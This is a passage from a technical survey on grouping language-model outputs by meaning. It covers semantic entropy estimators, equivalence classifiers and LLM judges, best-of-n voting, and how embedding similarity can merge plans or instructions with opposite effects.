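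Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. The Good–Turing method uses the number of species caught exactly once. For *n* outputs in *k* groups, of which *f* have a single member, it estimates *kn*/(*n* − *f*) meanings in total. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 outputs give 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings.

The same idea can correct the entropy. The method estimates the coverage, here meaning the proportion of the distribution that the sample has captured, as *C* = 1 − *f*/*n*. It multiplies each group's share *p* by *C* and then divides each entropy term by the chance that a group of that size would appear in the sample at all:

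*H* = −Σ *Cp* ln(*Cp*) / (1 − (1 − *Cp*)ⁿ)

In the example, *C* is 0.9, and the estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. Most of the increase comes from the group with one member, which represents similar groups that are absent from the sample.

McCabe and colleagues combined Good–Turing with an estimate based on the entailment probabilities between all pairs, which also works when every output is in its own group. They tried to match the entropy from 100 samples using only ten. Of the three estimators they compared, the combined one had the smallest error for all five models and all four sets of questions. For one Mistral model on a reading-comprehension set, the mean squared error fell from 1.37 to 0.68. They used no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

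*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian method to reduce the number of samples needed. The method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and updates them as answers arrive. It also uses the fact that a meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the different texts already seen with that meaning. On average, it needed 59 percent as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to detect wrong answers equally well. It can also draw more samples for hard questions and stop early on easy ones.

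These corrections help someone decide whether to sample more plans. In the Good–Turing method, *f*/*n* estimates the chance that the next output will have a new meaning, which is about 10 percent in the example. But the estimate assumes that the groups are right. If the checker wrongly splits one output from the group of six, the groups become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the estimated number of meanings rises from 3.3 to 5. The sample now has four groups, so a fifth meaning seems to be missing.

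No estimator can detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledges this limit in the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, which describes the 2024 study: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He adds that confident, systematic failures are the most dangerous.

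Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, try to reduce this problem by letting an answer belong partly to several groups and raising the uncertainty score when the largest group is loose or has few members. In their illustration, nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The score starts at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, just below the cutoff of 0.58 for withholding an answer. The adjustment raises it to 0.62, so the system withholds "Sydney". But the adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, *u*/(1 − *u*), so a score of 0 stays at 0. If all ten samples had named Sydney and formed one group, the system would have returned the wrong answer. Likewise, if every sampled plan deletes the logs without making a copy, grouping puts all the plans in one group and doesn't reveal that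 the copy is missing.

### A trained classifier of functional equivalence

Entailment is often too strict a test for creative or open-ended outputs. Two stories with the same plot but different character names do not entail each other, yet someone who has read one gains little from the other. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines functional equivalence by how much a user who has seen one output gains from the other. Tan and colleagues later adopted this criterion.

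Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of model outputs by this criterion. They trained a newer DeBERTa model on 1,000 of the pairs, and it agreed with the human labels on 79 of the other 100. With so few test pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70 to 86 percent.

To form groups, their program compares each new output with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The output joins the first group for which the classifier returns "equivalent", or starts a new group if there is none. The number of groups among *k* outputs is the benchmark's main measure, distinct-*k*. For the five plans, a perfect classifier would give a distinct-5 of 3.

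A second measure, utility, combines variety with quality. It scores each output's quality from 1 to 10 but counts a repeat as zero. Each output has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, because a user may stop reading.

The published scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, sampled ten times per prompt at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct outputs, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.25 and GPT-4o 2.88. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, against 3.27 for GPT-4o, so a higher count can mean more poor answers. The 2026 counts by Tan and colleagues are in a similar range, though they come from different queries and a different judge.

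An accuracy of 79 percent may be good enough to rank models by variety, but it is not clearly good enough to hide plans. Hiding plans safely depends on how many of the pairs that the classifier merges are really different. Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.811. F1 equals 2*t*/(2*t* + *e*), where *t* is the number of equivalent pairs that the classifier got right and *e* is the number of errors. With 21 errors, *t* is about 45. If a false merge is 19 times as harmful as a false split, false merges must stay below 5 percent of all merges. To meet that limit, no more than 2 of the 21 errors could be false merges.

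Errors also build up as the number of groups grows, as with cosines. If the classifier wrongly merged 10 percent of different pairs, independently of one another, a new plan would have only a 12 percent chance of being recognized as new after comparison with twenty groups. The program stops at the first match, so it never compares the new plan with the remaining groups.

Whether P1 and P3 should count as the same depends on the user. A manager who wants the disk cleared and has no use for old logs might gain nothing from seeing both, but one with a legal duty to keep the logs would gain a great deal. The classifier has these facts only if the prompt includes them. The benchmark's prompts are requests for things like riddles, car recommendations and African capitals, so the classifier would need new labels from people who make decisions about servers.

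### An LLM judge with stated criteria

An LLM judge needs no training set, because the prompt can state what counts as the same. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to remove duplicate scientific hypotheses. Its system explores a dataset, proposes up to 500 hypotheses and tests each by running code. Some of the hypotheses repeat others in different words.

Each hypothesis comes with a breakdown into its context, its variables and the relationship between those variables. For "among adults over 60, higher income goes with better memory", the context is adults over 60, the variables are income and memory, and the relationship is that they rise together. Two hypotheses are equivalent only if all three parts match. Changing just the context to adults under 30, or just the relationship so that memory falls as income rises, produces a hypothesis that isn't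 equivalent but could share nearly all its words with the original.

The program first runs agglomerative clustering on the embeddings, which produces a tree of proposed merges, closest first. For each proposed merge, it gives GPT-4o a representative hypothesis from each side, along with its breakdown, and asks several times whether the two are equivalent. It merges the groups only if more than 70 percent of the verdicts are "true".

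Repeating the question helps when the judge's verdicts on a pair vary. If GPT-4o returned "true" for a doubtful pair 60 percent of the time, a single verdict would merge the pair in 60 percent of runs. Requiring at least eight of ten verdicts to be "true" would reduce that to about 17 percent. Repetition doesn't help when the judge is consistently wrong about a pair, and a 70 percent share of "true" verdicts doesn't mean a 70 percent probability that the merge is correct. As with cosines, measuring how often merges at a given share are correct requires labeled pairs.

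This breakdown would help only partly with the five plans. P1 and P3 have the same context, a full file server, and involve the same things, old logs and disk space. They differ in what happens to the logs, which a judge would have to detect under "relationships", a heading meant for statistics. A prompt for plans needs its own headings, because a judge can apply the listed criteria strictly and still miss a difference they don't cover.

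### What it costs to check pairs

One hundred outputs make 4,950 pairs, and an entailment check needs two comparisons per pair, or 9,900 in total. This is practical with a small entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that one comparison with DeBERTa-large takes less time than generating one token with their main model. An LLM judge that gives ten verdicts per pair would need 49,500 calls for the same outputs.

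Comparing each output with only one member of each group avoids many comparisons when the pool is repetitive. If a hundred outputs form ten groups, the program makes at most 945 comparisons. If they all differ in meaning, it still makes 4,950. OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering a question once, but that estimate is for only about five samples.

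Embeddings can further reduce the number of pairs the judge has to check by making a shortlist. Agarwal and colleagues use their tree for this. A tree over 500 hypotheses proposes 499 merges, compared with 124,750 possible pairs. This works only if the shortlist includes the right pairs. The table shows how different shortlists affect the grouping of the five plans, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

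| Pairs that the judge checks | Number checked | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10 | {P1, P2} {P3} {P4, P5} |
| Each plan against one member of each group | 7 | {P1, P2} {P3} {P4, P5} |
| Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.78 | 3 | {P1, P2} {P3} {P4, P5} |
| Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.85 | 1 | all separate |
| Merges proposed by an embedding tree | 2 | {P1} {P2} {P3} {P4, P5} |
| Pairs from 0.78 to 0.90, with automatic merging above 0.90 | 2 | {P1, P2, P3} {P4, P5} |

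At 0.85, the only pair on the shortlist is P1 and P3. The judge correctly rejects it but never receives the two pairs of paraphrases. The embedding tree also fails, though less obviously. It first proposes P1 and P3, which the judge rejects. When it next proposes a match for P2, it tries to join P2 to the branch that holds P1 and P3. The procedure, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, skips branches whose members the judge has already found to be different, so the judge seems never to compare P1 with P2.

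These mistakes are false splits, which take up some of the reader's time. A shortlist that only removes pairs from consideration cannot cause a false merge, since every merge still needs the judge's approval. The approach in the last row of the table is more dangerous, because the program saves calls by merging the closest pairs without a check, and P3 disappears into P1's group even though the judge is perfect. Two plans that differ by a single clause would also have a very high cosine, so a high cosine does not make it safe to skip the check.

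It therefore makes sense to set the cutoff low and use the embedding only to rule pairs out. To estimate how many paraphrases the shortlist misses, the operator can send the judge a random sample of the excluded pairs. If the judge finds equivalent pairs among them, the cutoff is too high or the encoder is unsuitable.

### When verdicts conflict

Comparing an output with only one member of a group is safe only if the verdicts are transitive, and a model's verdicts may not be. The model can judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C.

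A vague output can match two outputs that don't match each other. Suppose plan A deletes logs older than 30 days, plan B deletes "old logs", and plan C deletes logs older than a year. A judge could reasonably accept B as a restatement of either A or C, though A and C would leave very different records. If B comes first, A and C both match it and all three are grouped together. If A comes first, B joins A and C stays apart. If C comes first and B comes before A, B joins C instead. The grouping therefore still depends on the order of the outputs, even though the program no longer relies on distances between embeddings.

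Functional equivalence may not be transitive even when people judge it, because small differences can add up along a series of stories, as in chaining. NoveltyBench randomly picks which member of a group to compare against, so it could group the same series differently from one run to the next.

A program can find these conflicts by checking every pair within each finished group. For ten groups of ten outputs, that takes 450 more comparisons, far fewer than the 4,950 for the whole pool. If any pair fails, it is safest for plans to split the group so that every pair in each new group matches, as complete linkage does with distances. In the example, this gives {A, B} and {C}, or {A} and {B, C}. Neither split is quite right, because B doesn't specify which logs it would delete. It would be more useful to flag B and have the model state the cutoff date before grouping it.

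### Long outputs that agree in part

A short answer usually makes one claim, but a plan makes many, and two plans can agree on most of them. A yes-or-no test for same meaning can't distinguish plans that differ in one step from plans that differ in every step.

Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem when they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive online biographies. They extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies. Sampling a sentence again didn't help, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Instead, they had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they grouped these answers and the original claim by meaning and computed the entropy. Treating high-entropy claims as doubtful detected false claims better than directly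 asking the model whether they were true.

That method scores claims rather than grouping whole biographies, but its first step can also be applied to plans. A program can split each plan into claims about what it does and check whether the other plan supports each one. P1 supports P3's claim that the server will delete the old logs, but P3 does not support P1's claim that a copy will exist afterwards. The result is a specific difference that a person can read, whereas an entailment model would return only "contradiction" or "neutral".

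If the program reduces the list to a percentage, it loses the record of which steps differ. Two twenty-step plans that match in nineteen steps would score 95 percent, whether the remaining step sends a courtesy email or wipes the old server. To tell those cases apart, the program has to keep the unmatched steps and compare what each would do.

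## Does grouping improve best-of-n selection?

A program can use the same groups for best-of-n selection in two opposite ways. *One-per-group selection* keeps one output from each group, which gives a later judge a more varied set of candidates. *Voting by group size* keeps only the largest group, on the theory that a model's most common answer is probably right.

Suppose a hundred samples contain one wrong answer 90 times, another wrong answer 6 times and the correct answer 4 times. Selecting one answer per group gives a judge three answers, one of them correct, whereas three samples picked at random would include the correct answer only about 12 percent of the time. The judge must still be good enough to recognize the correct answer. Voting needs no judge, but it relies on the model usually being right. It returns the common wrong answer here, and would return the correct answer if that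 were the one that occurred 90 times. In that case, one-per-group selection would still require the judge to reject two wrong answers.

### Coverage and repeated samples

One-per-group selection aims to raise coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the retained outputs is correct. If each sample has probability *p* of being correct and the samples are independent, all *n* of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected coverage is

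1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 5 percent, 25 samples give a coverage of 72 percent and 100 samples give 99 percent.

Coverage over a set of problems is usually lower than the formula gives for the average *p*, because *p* differs between problems. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 40 percent of the time and repeats the same mistake on the other half every time. Its average accuracy is 20 percent, so the formula gives 89 percent coverage from ten samples. Actual coverage is just under 50 percent, and more samples cannot raise it above 50 percent.

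The formula also overstates coverage when the retained outputs depend on one another. If 25 outputs are rewordings of five solutions, they count as about five independent attempts. At a *p* of 5 percent, that lowers coverage from 72 percent to about 23 percent.

Grouping can't add a correct answer to the pool. A program that keeps 25 of 100 outputs has at most the coverage of all 100, so keeping one output per group is worthwhile only when the judge can't examine them all.

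### Keeping one output per group

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, measured how much coverage remains after keeping only a few outputs. They generated 100 responses to each problem with Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and BBH (harder reasoning tasks). One method kept the *k* responses to which the model assigned the highest probability. Another used *k*-means on sentence embeddings to sort the responses into *k* groups, then kept the most probable response from each.

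With 25 responses kept, grouping reached up to 95 percent coverage, compared with 92 percent for keeping the most probable responses overall. With three kept, its advantage was 3 to 4 percentage points. Grouping by meaning also beat grouping by overlapping runs of characters. Encoder size made little difference. With ten responses kept, coverage was 91.7 percent with a 0.5-billion-parameter encoder and 91.8 percent with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

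These gains may overstate the benefit of grouping, because the comparison doesn't include a random selection. A model's most probable responses tend to resemble each other, so 25 responses picked at random might also have beaten the most probable ones.

For one GSM8K problem, about arranging a band in rows, 22 of the 100 responses were correct, and nine of the ten groups contained at least one correct response. Ten responses drawn at random from the 100 would have included a correct one about 93 percent of the time, so grouping could hardly improve coverage here. It did improve the judge's odds of choosing a correct response. The judge saw only the most probable response from each group, and 50 percent of those were correct, compared with 22 percent of the full pool. Some of that improvement may come from picking probable responses rather than from the grouping.

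The correct responses were spread over nine groups because the program embedded whole solutions, so it grouped them more by how they were written than by their final number. For a problem like this, it would be simpler to extract the final numbers and keep one response for each. If the list has room for every distinct number, it is certain to include the correct one.

Shi and colleagues describe generating a large pool of outputs and then grouping them as ideal in principle but "computationally prohibitive." Their alternative, SemDiD, steers outputs away from each other during generation. It runs several searches in parallel, one of which always takes the most probable next token. Each of the others repeatedly drafts several short continuations, embeds them, and favors those that are probable enough and move away from the other searches. On nine benchmarks, SemDiD raised coverage at 25 outputs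 by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

The paper's claim about how much computation SemDiD needs is hard to reconcile with its own formula. In a typical setting, each search keeps three partial outputs and drafts about three continuations of each, so it does about nine times the model computation of one ordinary sample. 25 SemDiD outputs would therefore take as much computation as 225 ordinary samples, more than twice the pool of 100 that the grouping experiment used. The actual amount is lower because drafts can stop early at punctuation and the software reuses earlier computation. Shi and colleagues report that SemDiD takes only 25 to 35 percent longer than group beam search, but group beam search also keeps several partial outputs per search.

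Grouping itself takes little time. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) grouped 64 samples per prompt and found that embedding and clustering took negligible time compared with generation. Most of the added compute goes into generating the extra samples. Generating 100 outputs to keep 25 takes four times as much compute as generating 25, which is a good reason not to do it for an easy question but isn't prohibitive. Shi and colleagues themselves recommend grouping afterwards when there is enough compute to generate a large pool.

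A separate test of SemDiD supports keeping only one output per group. With ten outputs in total on GSM8K, coverage was 94.8 percent for ten searches with one output each, 94.5 percent for five searches with two each, and 84.3 percent for a single search with ten. The comparison changes how outputs are generated as well as how they are selected, so it isn't direct evidence about grouping outputs that already exist.

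Higher coverage helps only if the judge can identify the correct output. When Shi and colleagues used PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, to choose among the outputs, SemDiD still performed best, but by modest margins. A tool that shows a person one plan from each group has the same limitation, because the person must identify which plan is good.

### Voting when answers have no fixed form

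Voting by group size doesn't require a judge. The standard version, self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most frequent one. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but fails when the same answer can be written in many ways.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le's *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) gives an example from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six of ten samples gave the correct frequency, γB, but wrote it in six different ways, such as "gamma\*B" and "\gamma B", some with stray text attached. The other four samples were wrong and differed from one another. Exact matching therefore gave each of the ten answers one vote, and the tie-break picked a wrong one.

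Several methods from 2026 use embeddings to recognize such answers as the same. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) presents *embedding-based agreement*, which groups answers by agglomerative clustering, chooses the number of groups by the silhouette score, and returns the answer nearest the center of the largest group. *Semantic cluster voting*, which Ahmed and Elafifi tested, is similar but stops merging groups at the largest jump in distance and returns the largest group's medoid. For math, it returns the most frequent answer in that group.

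The *radial consensus score* of Nguyen and colleagues selects an answer without grouping. It normalizes the embedding of each final answer, computes a weighted average of the embeddings, and returns the answer whose embedding is nearest to that average. The weights can be equal, or they can depend on an answer's frequency, its similarity to the others, or its probability under the model.

*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the sampling and the vote. It starts responses from opening tokens whose probability ranks follow the Fibonacci sequence (first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on), because openings with neighboring ranks often lead to the same mistake. It also backs up and branches when the model's confidence drops partway through a response. The greedy seed algorithm then groups the final answers at a threshold of 0.8. Each answer's confidence depends mainly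 on the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each step. The method adds up the confidence in each group and returns the first answer from the group with the highest total.

The table gives one favorable and one unfavorable result for each method.

| Method | Favorable result | Unfavorable result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-based agreement | Competition math, Llama 8B: 63.9%, against 52.8% for one sample | Same test: exact-match voting reached 71.9% |
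| Radial consensus score, equal weights | Average of five benchmarks, Qwen 3B: 57.0%, against 51.6% for exact-match voting | Same average, Llama 3B: 56.7%, against 58.3% for one greedy output |
| GCoT-Decoding | Reading comprehension, Gemma 7B: 54.6%, against 42.8% for one greedy output | Pronoun questions, Qwen 14B: 38.9%, against 44.4% for one greedy output |
| Semantic cluster voting | Competition math, Qwen 3B: 67.5%, against 59% for one sample | Open-ended text: at most 0.30 points better on a ten-point scale |

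The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the models, tasks and numbers of samples differ. All of the models are also small by current standards.

Ontalvilla and colleagues drew up to 256 samples per problem. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with unit tests, their method raised accuracy from 66.0 to 70.1 percent for Llama 8B and from 83.5 to 88.1 percent for Qwen 8B. For news summaries, the gain was less than one point of Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Larger models gained less. Llama 70B rose from 79.9 to 82.1 percent on HumanEval with 64 samples but only to 80.6 percent with 256, and Qwen 32B's summaries didn't improve.

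The paper also compares embedding-based agreement with universal self-consistency, which shows a model its own samples and asks it to pick the most consistent one. With eight samples, universal self-consistency did slightly better for Llama 8B on HumanEval, scoring 70.0 percent against 68.7. With 128 samples, it fell to 67.5 percent, while embedding-based agreement rose to 70.1. Some of these differences are within the variation between repeated trials, but the contrast makes sense because a long list of samples makes the model's choice harder but gives a clustering program more data.

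### Which text to compare, and whether groups matter

Voting works better on extracted answers than on whole responses. Ontalvilla and colleagues say their method gains up to 17 points over a random choice on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their tables show gains of at most 12.4 points when the method embeds whole responses and about 16 when it embeds only the extracted answers. For Llama 8B with 256 samples and their main encoder, accuracy was 63.9% with whole responses, 69.2% with extracted answers and 71.9% with exact-match voting. Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they embedded the full reasoning, because shared wording made the responses hard to tell apart. Embeddings are most useful for short answers that have no standard form, such as γB.

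Whether the vote needs groups is less clear. For Llama 8B on MATH500, choosing the response nearest the center of the whole pool gave 63.9 percent, the same as choosing from the largest group. Ontalvilla and colleagues describe the two approaches as nearly equivalent for both of their 8-billion-parameter models, but their figures for Qwen 8B don't support that. The largest group gave 89.9 percent, while the response nearest the center gave 85.3 percent, barely above the 84.5 percent for a single sample. Ahmed and Elafifi found no benefit from groups. On open-ended text, plain voting over all 64 samples scored 7.93 and semantic cluster voting scored 7.91, and both got 74 percent on a set of 50 math problems.

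The radial consensus score is a vote without groups that picks the answer nearest the average *c*. When all the vectors have length 1, this is the answer whose vector *u* has the largest dot product *u*·*c*. With equal weights, that dot product is the answer's average cosine similarity to every answer in the pool, including itself. The score therefore picks the answer most similar on average to all the others, which is also the medoid if distances are squared.

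Nguyen and colleagues report a medoid version separately, and it averages 55.6 percent for Qwen 3B, compared with 57.0 percent for the equal-weight version. If both follow the published formulas, they should choose the same answer except in ties. The gap probably comes from tie-breaking or another software detail, so a difference of a point or two between selection methods may not mean much.

The gains over exact-match voting also depend on sample quality. Nguyen and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1 and kept empty and garbled outputs in the pool. For Llama 3B, exact-match voting averaged 53.6 percent, below the 58.3 percent for a single greedy output. The equal-weight version recovered only part of that loss, while the version weighted by the model's own probabilities averaged 60.2 percent. Across five models and five benchmarks, the equal-weight version significantly beat exact-match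 voting in 15 of 25 combinations.

A perfect judge would have scored about 79 percent with the same ten samples from either 3B model. The samples therefore included correct answers to roughly a fifth of the questions that every voting method missed, and only a better judge could have picked them out.

Much of the gain from GCoT-Decoding comes from its sampling. When Luo and colleagues replaced their choice of opening tokens with ordinary temperature sampling and kept the grouping, Gemma 7B's accuracy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fell from 54.6 to 45.0 percent. Grouping also helped, since returning the single most confident response instead gave 41.9 percent. Using a language model to combine the answers was slightly more accurate than grouping them, at 55.8 percent, but it added 8.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 for grouping.

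On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Gemma 7B got 22.8 percent right with GCoT-Decoding and 43.8 percent with an older method that measures confidence on the final number alone. As with embedding-based agreement, a method designed for free-form answers can do worse than a simpler one when the answers have a fixed form.

### Why voting does little for open-ended text

Semantic cluster voting hardly improved open-ended text because the samples were so alike. Ahmed and Elafifi used 120 requests for tasks such as brainstorming, creative writing and general knowledge. For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest group held a median of 97 percent of the samples. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed.

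Without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the same model had a median share of only 38 percent. But its outputs were much worse, and even with voting they weren't as good as a single response from the tuned model. According to the paper, both shares are based on eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can't produce a median of 97 percent, so the two figures may come from pools of different sizes.

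Raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's average rating of a single response fell by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale. Voting recovered about 0.17 points, leaving the result 0.64 points below a single response at temperature 1.

Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure counts responses as the same when they share a template but differ in substance. This matters when someone has to choose a plan. If one response about buying a horse mentions the cost of a vet and another doesn't, a buyer might decide differently depending on which one they read, but both would be in the largest group. Voting may barely raise the average rating of such responses and still discard information the buyer needed.

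### When the largest group is wrong

Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Luo and colleagues asked what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War are instances of. Three responses gave "diplomatic initiatives" or nearly the same words, one gave "international treaty formation", and one gave the correct answer, "historical wars". Choosing the largest group therefore selects "diplomatic initiatives".

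Adding up the confidences in each group reverses the result. The three similar answers had confidences of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.09, which total 0.49, while "historical wars" alone had 0.81. This works only if the model assigns lower confidence to wrong answers. If it repeated a mistake with high confidence, the wrong group would have both more members and more total confidence.

Drawing more samples doesn't fix voting when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. With ten samples, the right answer sometimes wins the vote by luck, but with a thousand it almost never does. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, rises with the number of samples and is already 97 percent at ten. Drawing more samples therefore favors one-per-group selection on the questions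 where voting fails.

Averaging embeddings has much the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues analyze a pool of *N* answers in which *k* correct ones form one cluster and the rest form another. They define a margin

Δ = ρ sin(θ/2)(2*k* − *N*)/*N*

where θ is the angle between the average directions of the clusters and ρ, which is at most 1, measures how tight the clusters are. If Δ is positive, equal weights select a correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*N*Δ²/2). For seven correct answers out of ten, an angle of 60 degrees and a ρ of 0.9, this guarantees only 15 percent, so it gives little assurance for pools as small as the ones they tested. If fewer than half of the answers are correct, Δ is negative and the method follows the wrong majority.

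Selection can still pick a correct answer when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers differ from each other. In a smaller version of the γB example, three of seven answers were correct and the four wrong ones fell into three clusters. The answer nearest the average was still correct.

Ahmed and Elafifi warn that when reasonable people differ on a question, voting systematically discards the minority view, and the user never learns that there was a choice. Voting could discard the reversible version of a plan, for example, because the model proposes it less often.

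### When the representative is worse than its group

Even if the vote picks a good group, the program can return a bad member of it. Suppose a group has four solutions to a math problem, three correct and one wrong. The wrong one uses the most conventional wording and makes an error in the last line. It has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to each of the correct ones, whose wording varies more and which have a similarity of 0.80 to each other. The total cosine distance is 0.3 for the wrong solution and 0.5 for each correct one, so the wrong solution is the medoid and the program returns it.

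This also happened in the band problem. Nine groups contained a correct response, but in four of them the representative, which is the most probable response, was wrong.

On SQuAD with Gemma 7B, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy depended far more on which answer represented each group than on the clustering algorithm. Accuracy ranged only from 54.4 to 54.7 percent across clustering algorithms. It was 54.6 percent when the first answer represented each group, 48.2 percent with the most confident answer and 47.8 percent with the one at the center. The first answer may have done better because it came from a more probable opening token than the later ones. In an ordinary pool, the samples are in random order, so the first has no such advantage.

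A safer procedure is to use embeddings only to find the group, then pick a member with a check related to quality, such as running unit tests on code or taking the most frequent final number. Where no such check exists, the program could pass several members of the group to the judge instead of one. This takes up more places on the list but reduces the risk of losing a good group because of a poor representative.

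### Merging steps in tree search

Grouping can also save computation before any output is complete. In tree search, a model proposes several next steps for a partial solution, extends some of them and repeats. If two proposed steps mean the same thing, the branches below them will largely duplicate each other, so the program can extend just one of the two steps.

Suppose the model proposes four steps at each point, only two of which differ in meaning, and the search is five steps deep. Extending every proposal requires generating 1,364 steps. Merging the duplicates at each level reduces this to 124, which is 91 percent fewer, not counting the work of checking for duplicates. If the search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each level, merging doesn't change the number of steps generated, but it makes room for different partial solutions.

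The checks have to be fast, because the program runs them at every level. A language model that takes several seconds to compare a handful of short steps could take more time than it saves. Embeddings are fast enough, but they can merge steps that differ in meaning. A false merge does more damage here than in a pool of finished solutions, because it removes every solution that would have followed from the lost step. For example, "divide both sides by x" and "divide both sides by x, treating x = 0 separately" are nearly identical as text, but only the second is sure to find every root of the equation.

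If the search ends in a vote, the program should also record how many proposals it merged into each step. Otherwise a step that the model proposed three times counts the same as one it proposed once, even though the vote depends on those counts.

### Counting good and distinct ideas

When someone asks for ideas, there is no correct answer for the samples to include and little reason to look for a consensus. Counting groups isn't enough either, because a model can produce many different ideas that are all poor. In NoveltyBench, the smallest Llama model had more than twice as many distinct outputs as GPT-4o but lower utility. IDEAgent (July 2026) counts only mutually distinct ideas above a quality bar, so rewording a good idea or adding bad ones doesn't raise the count.

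The number of distinct ideas that pass a quality bar can depend on whether the bar is applied before or after grouping. Suppose there are five outputs, and each needs at least 6 out of 10 to pass. A scores 8, and its rewording B scores 5. C scores 7, and its rewording D scores 9. E differs from all of them and scores 6. Applying the bar first removes only B, and grouping the other four leaves three distinct ideas. If the program groups first and chooses B to represent A, the bar removes that whole group, leaving two. It is therefore better to apply the bar before grouping, or to represent each group by its highest-scoring member.

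"Mutually distinct" also requires that no two ideas in the final set match. The count should be the size of the largest such set. Because similarity isn't transitive, the count a program reports can depend on which idea it keeps first, so a program that tries only one order may report fewer.

Judging which ideas are good enough is harder than grouping them. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best automatic evaluator agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance. The number of errors also grows with the pool. If a judge wrongly passes 5 percent of poor ideas, a thousand distinct poor ideas add about fifty to the count. A person can estimate this error by reading a random sample of the ideas that passed.

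## Can plans with different risks end up in the same group?

Yes, because two instructions with opposite effects can have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, gives an example from a clinical trial: "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the same sentence with "Administer" in place of "Withhold". The encoder of a working product gave the pair a similarity of 0.9608. A program with a threshold of 0.8, or even 0.95, would put them in the same group.

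The differences that matter between plans are decision-relevant, meaning they would change which plan a well-informed person chooses or permits. Differences in risk and reversibility are typical. The file-server example used invented cosines for five plans to show how a program could hide such a difference. Frias's audit, published in August 2026, tests whether this happens with real encoders. It covers software checks, including duplicate filters, that compute the cosine of two texts and act on a fixed threshold.

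### Why a reversal changes so few words

People usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word or two, but they replace most of it when they restate it in their own words. Frias measured this with lexical overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The two drug instructions have eleven words each and differ in one, so they share 10 of 12 distinct words, an overlap of 0.83. Across Frias's texts, ordinary reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements.

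An encoder that responds mainly to wording will place an instruction closer to its reversal than to a restatement of it. Frias tested this on 20 instructions with nine encoder configurations built from seven models. The reversal was closer to the original in all 180 cases, and the restatement was between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far away.

The reversals differ from the restatements in what they tell the reader to do, but they also share far more words with the original. Either difference could explain the result, so it doesn't show that embeddings can't represent a reversal at all. Frias briefly held a view similar to that one, then withdrew it for this reason.

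### Separating the decision from the wording

Frias built a set of texts with a two-by-two design to separate the two explanations. Each original instruction has four variants, which either keep or reverse the decision and share either many or few words with the original. The table gives invented examples for the instruction "Keep the old server for thirty days after the move."

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
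|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Keep the old server for thirty days following the move. | Don't retire the previous machine until a month has passed. |
| Opposite decision | Do not keep the old server for thirty days after the move. | Retire the previous machine as soon as migration finishes. |

The set has 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. One is to tell whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other is to tell whether a rewritten instruction still respects a constraint. Frias matched the overlap between same-decision and opposite-decision variants before running any encoder, so that the choice of texts could not favor a particular encoder.

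People who write test cases by hand tend to compare the bottom left of this table with the top right, because those are the natural ways to reverse and to restate something. Frias simulated that comparison and computed the AUROC, the probability that a same-decision pair has a higher cosine than an opposite-decision pair. It was 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning that every reversal had a higher cosine than every restatement, and at most 0.04 in the others.

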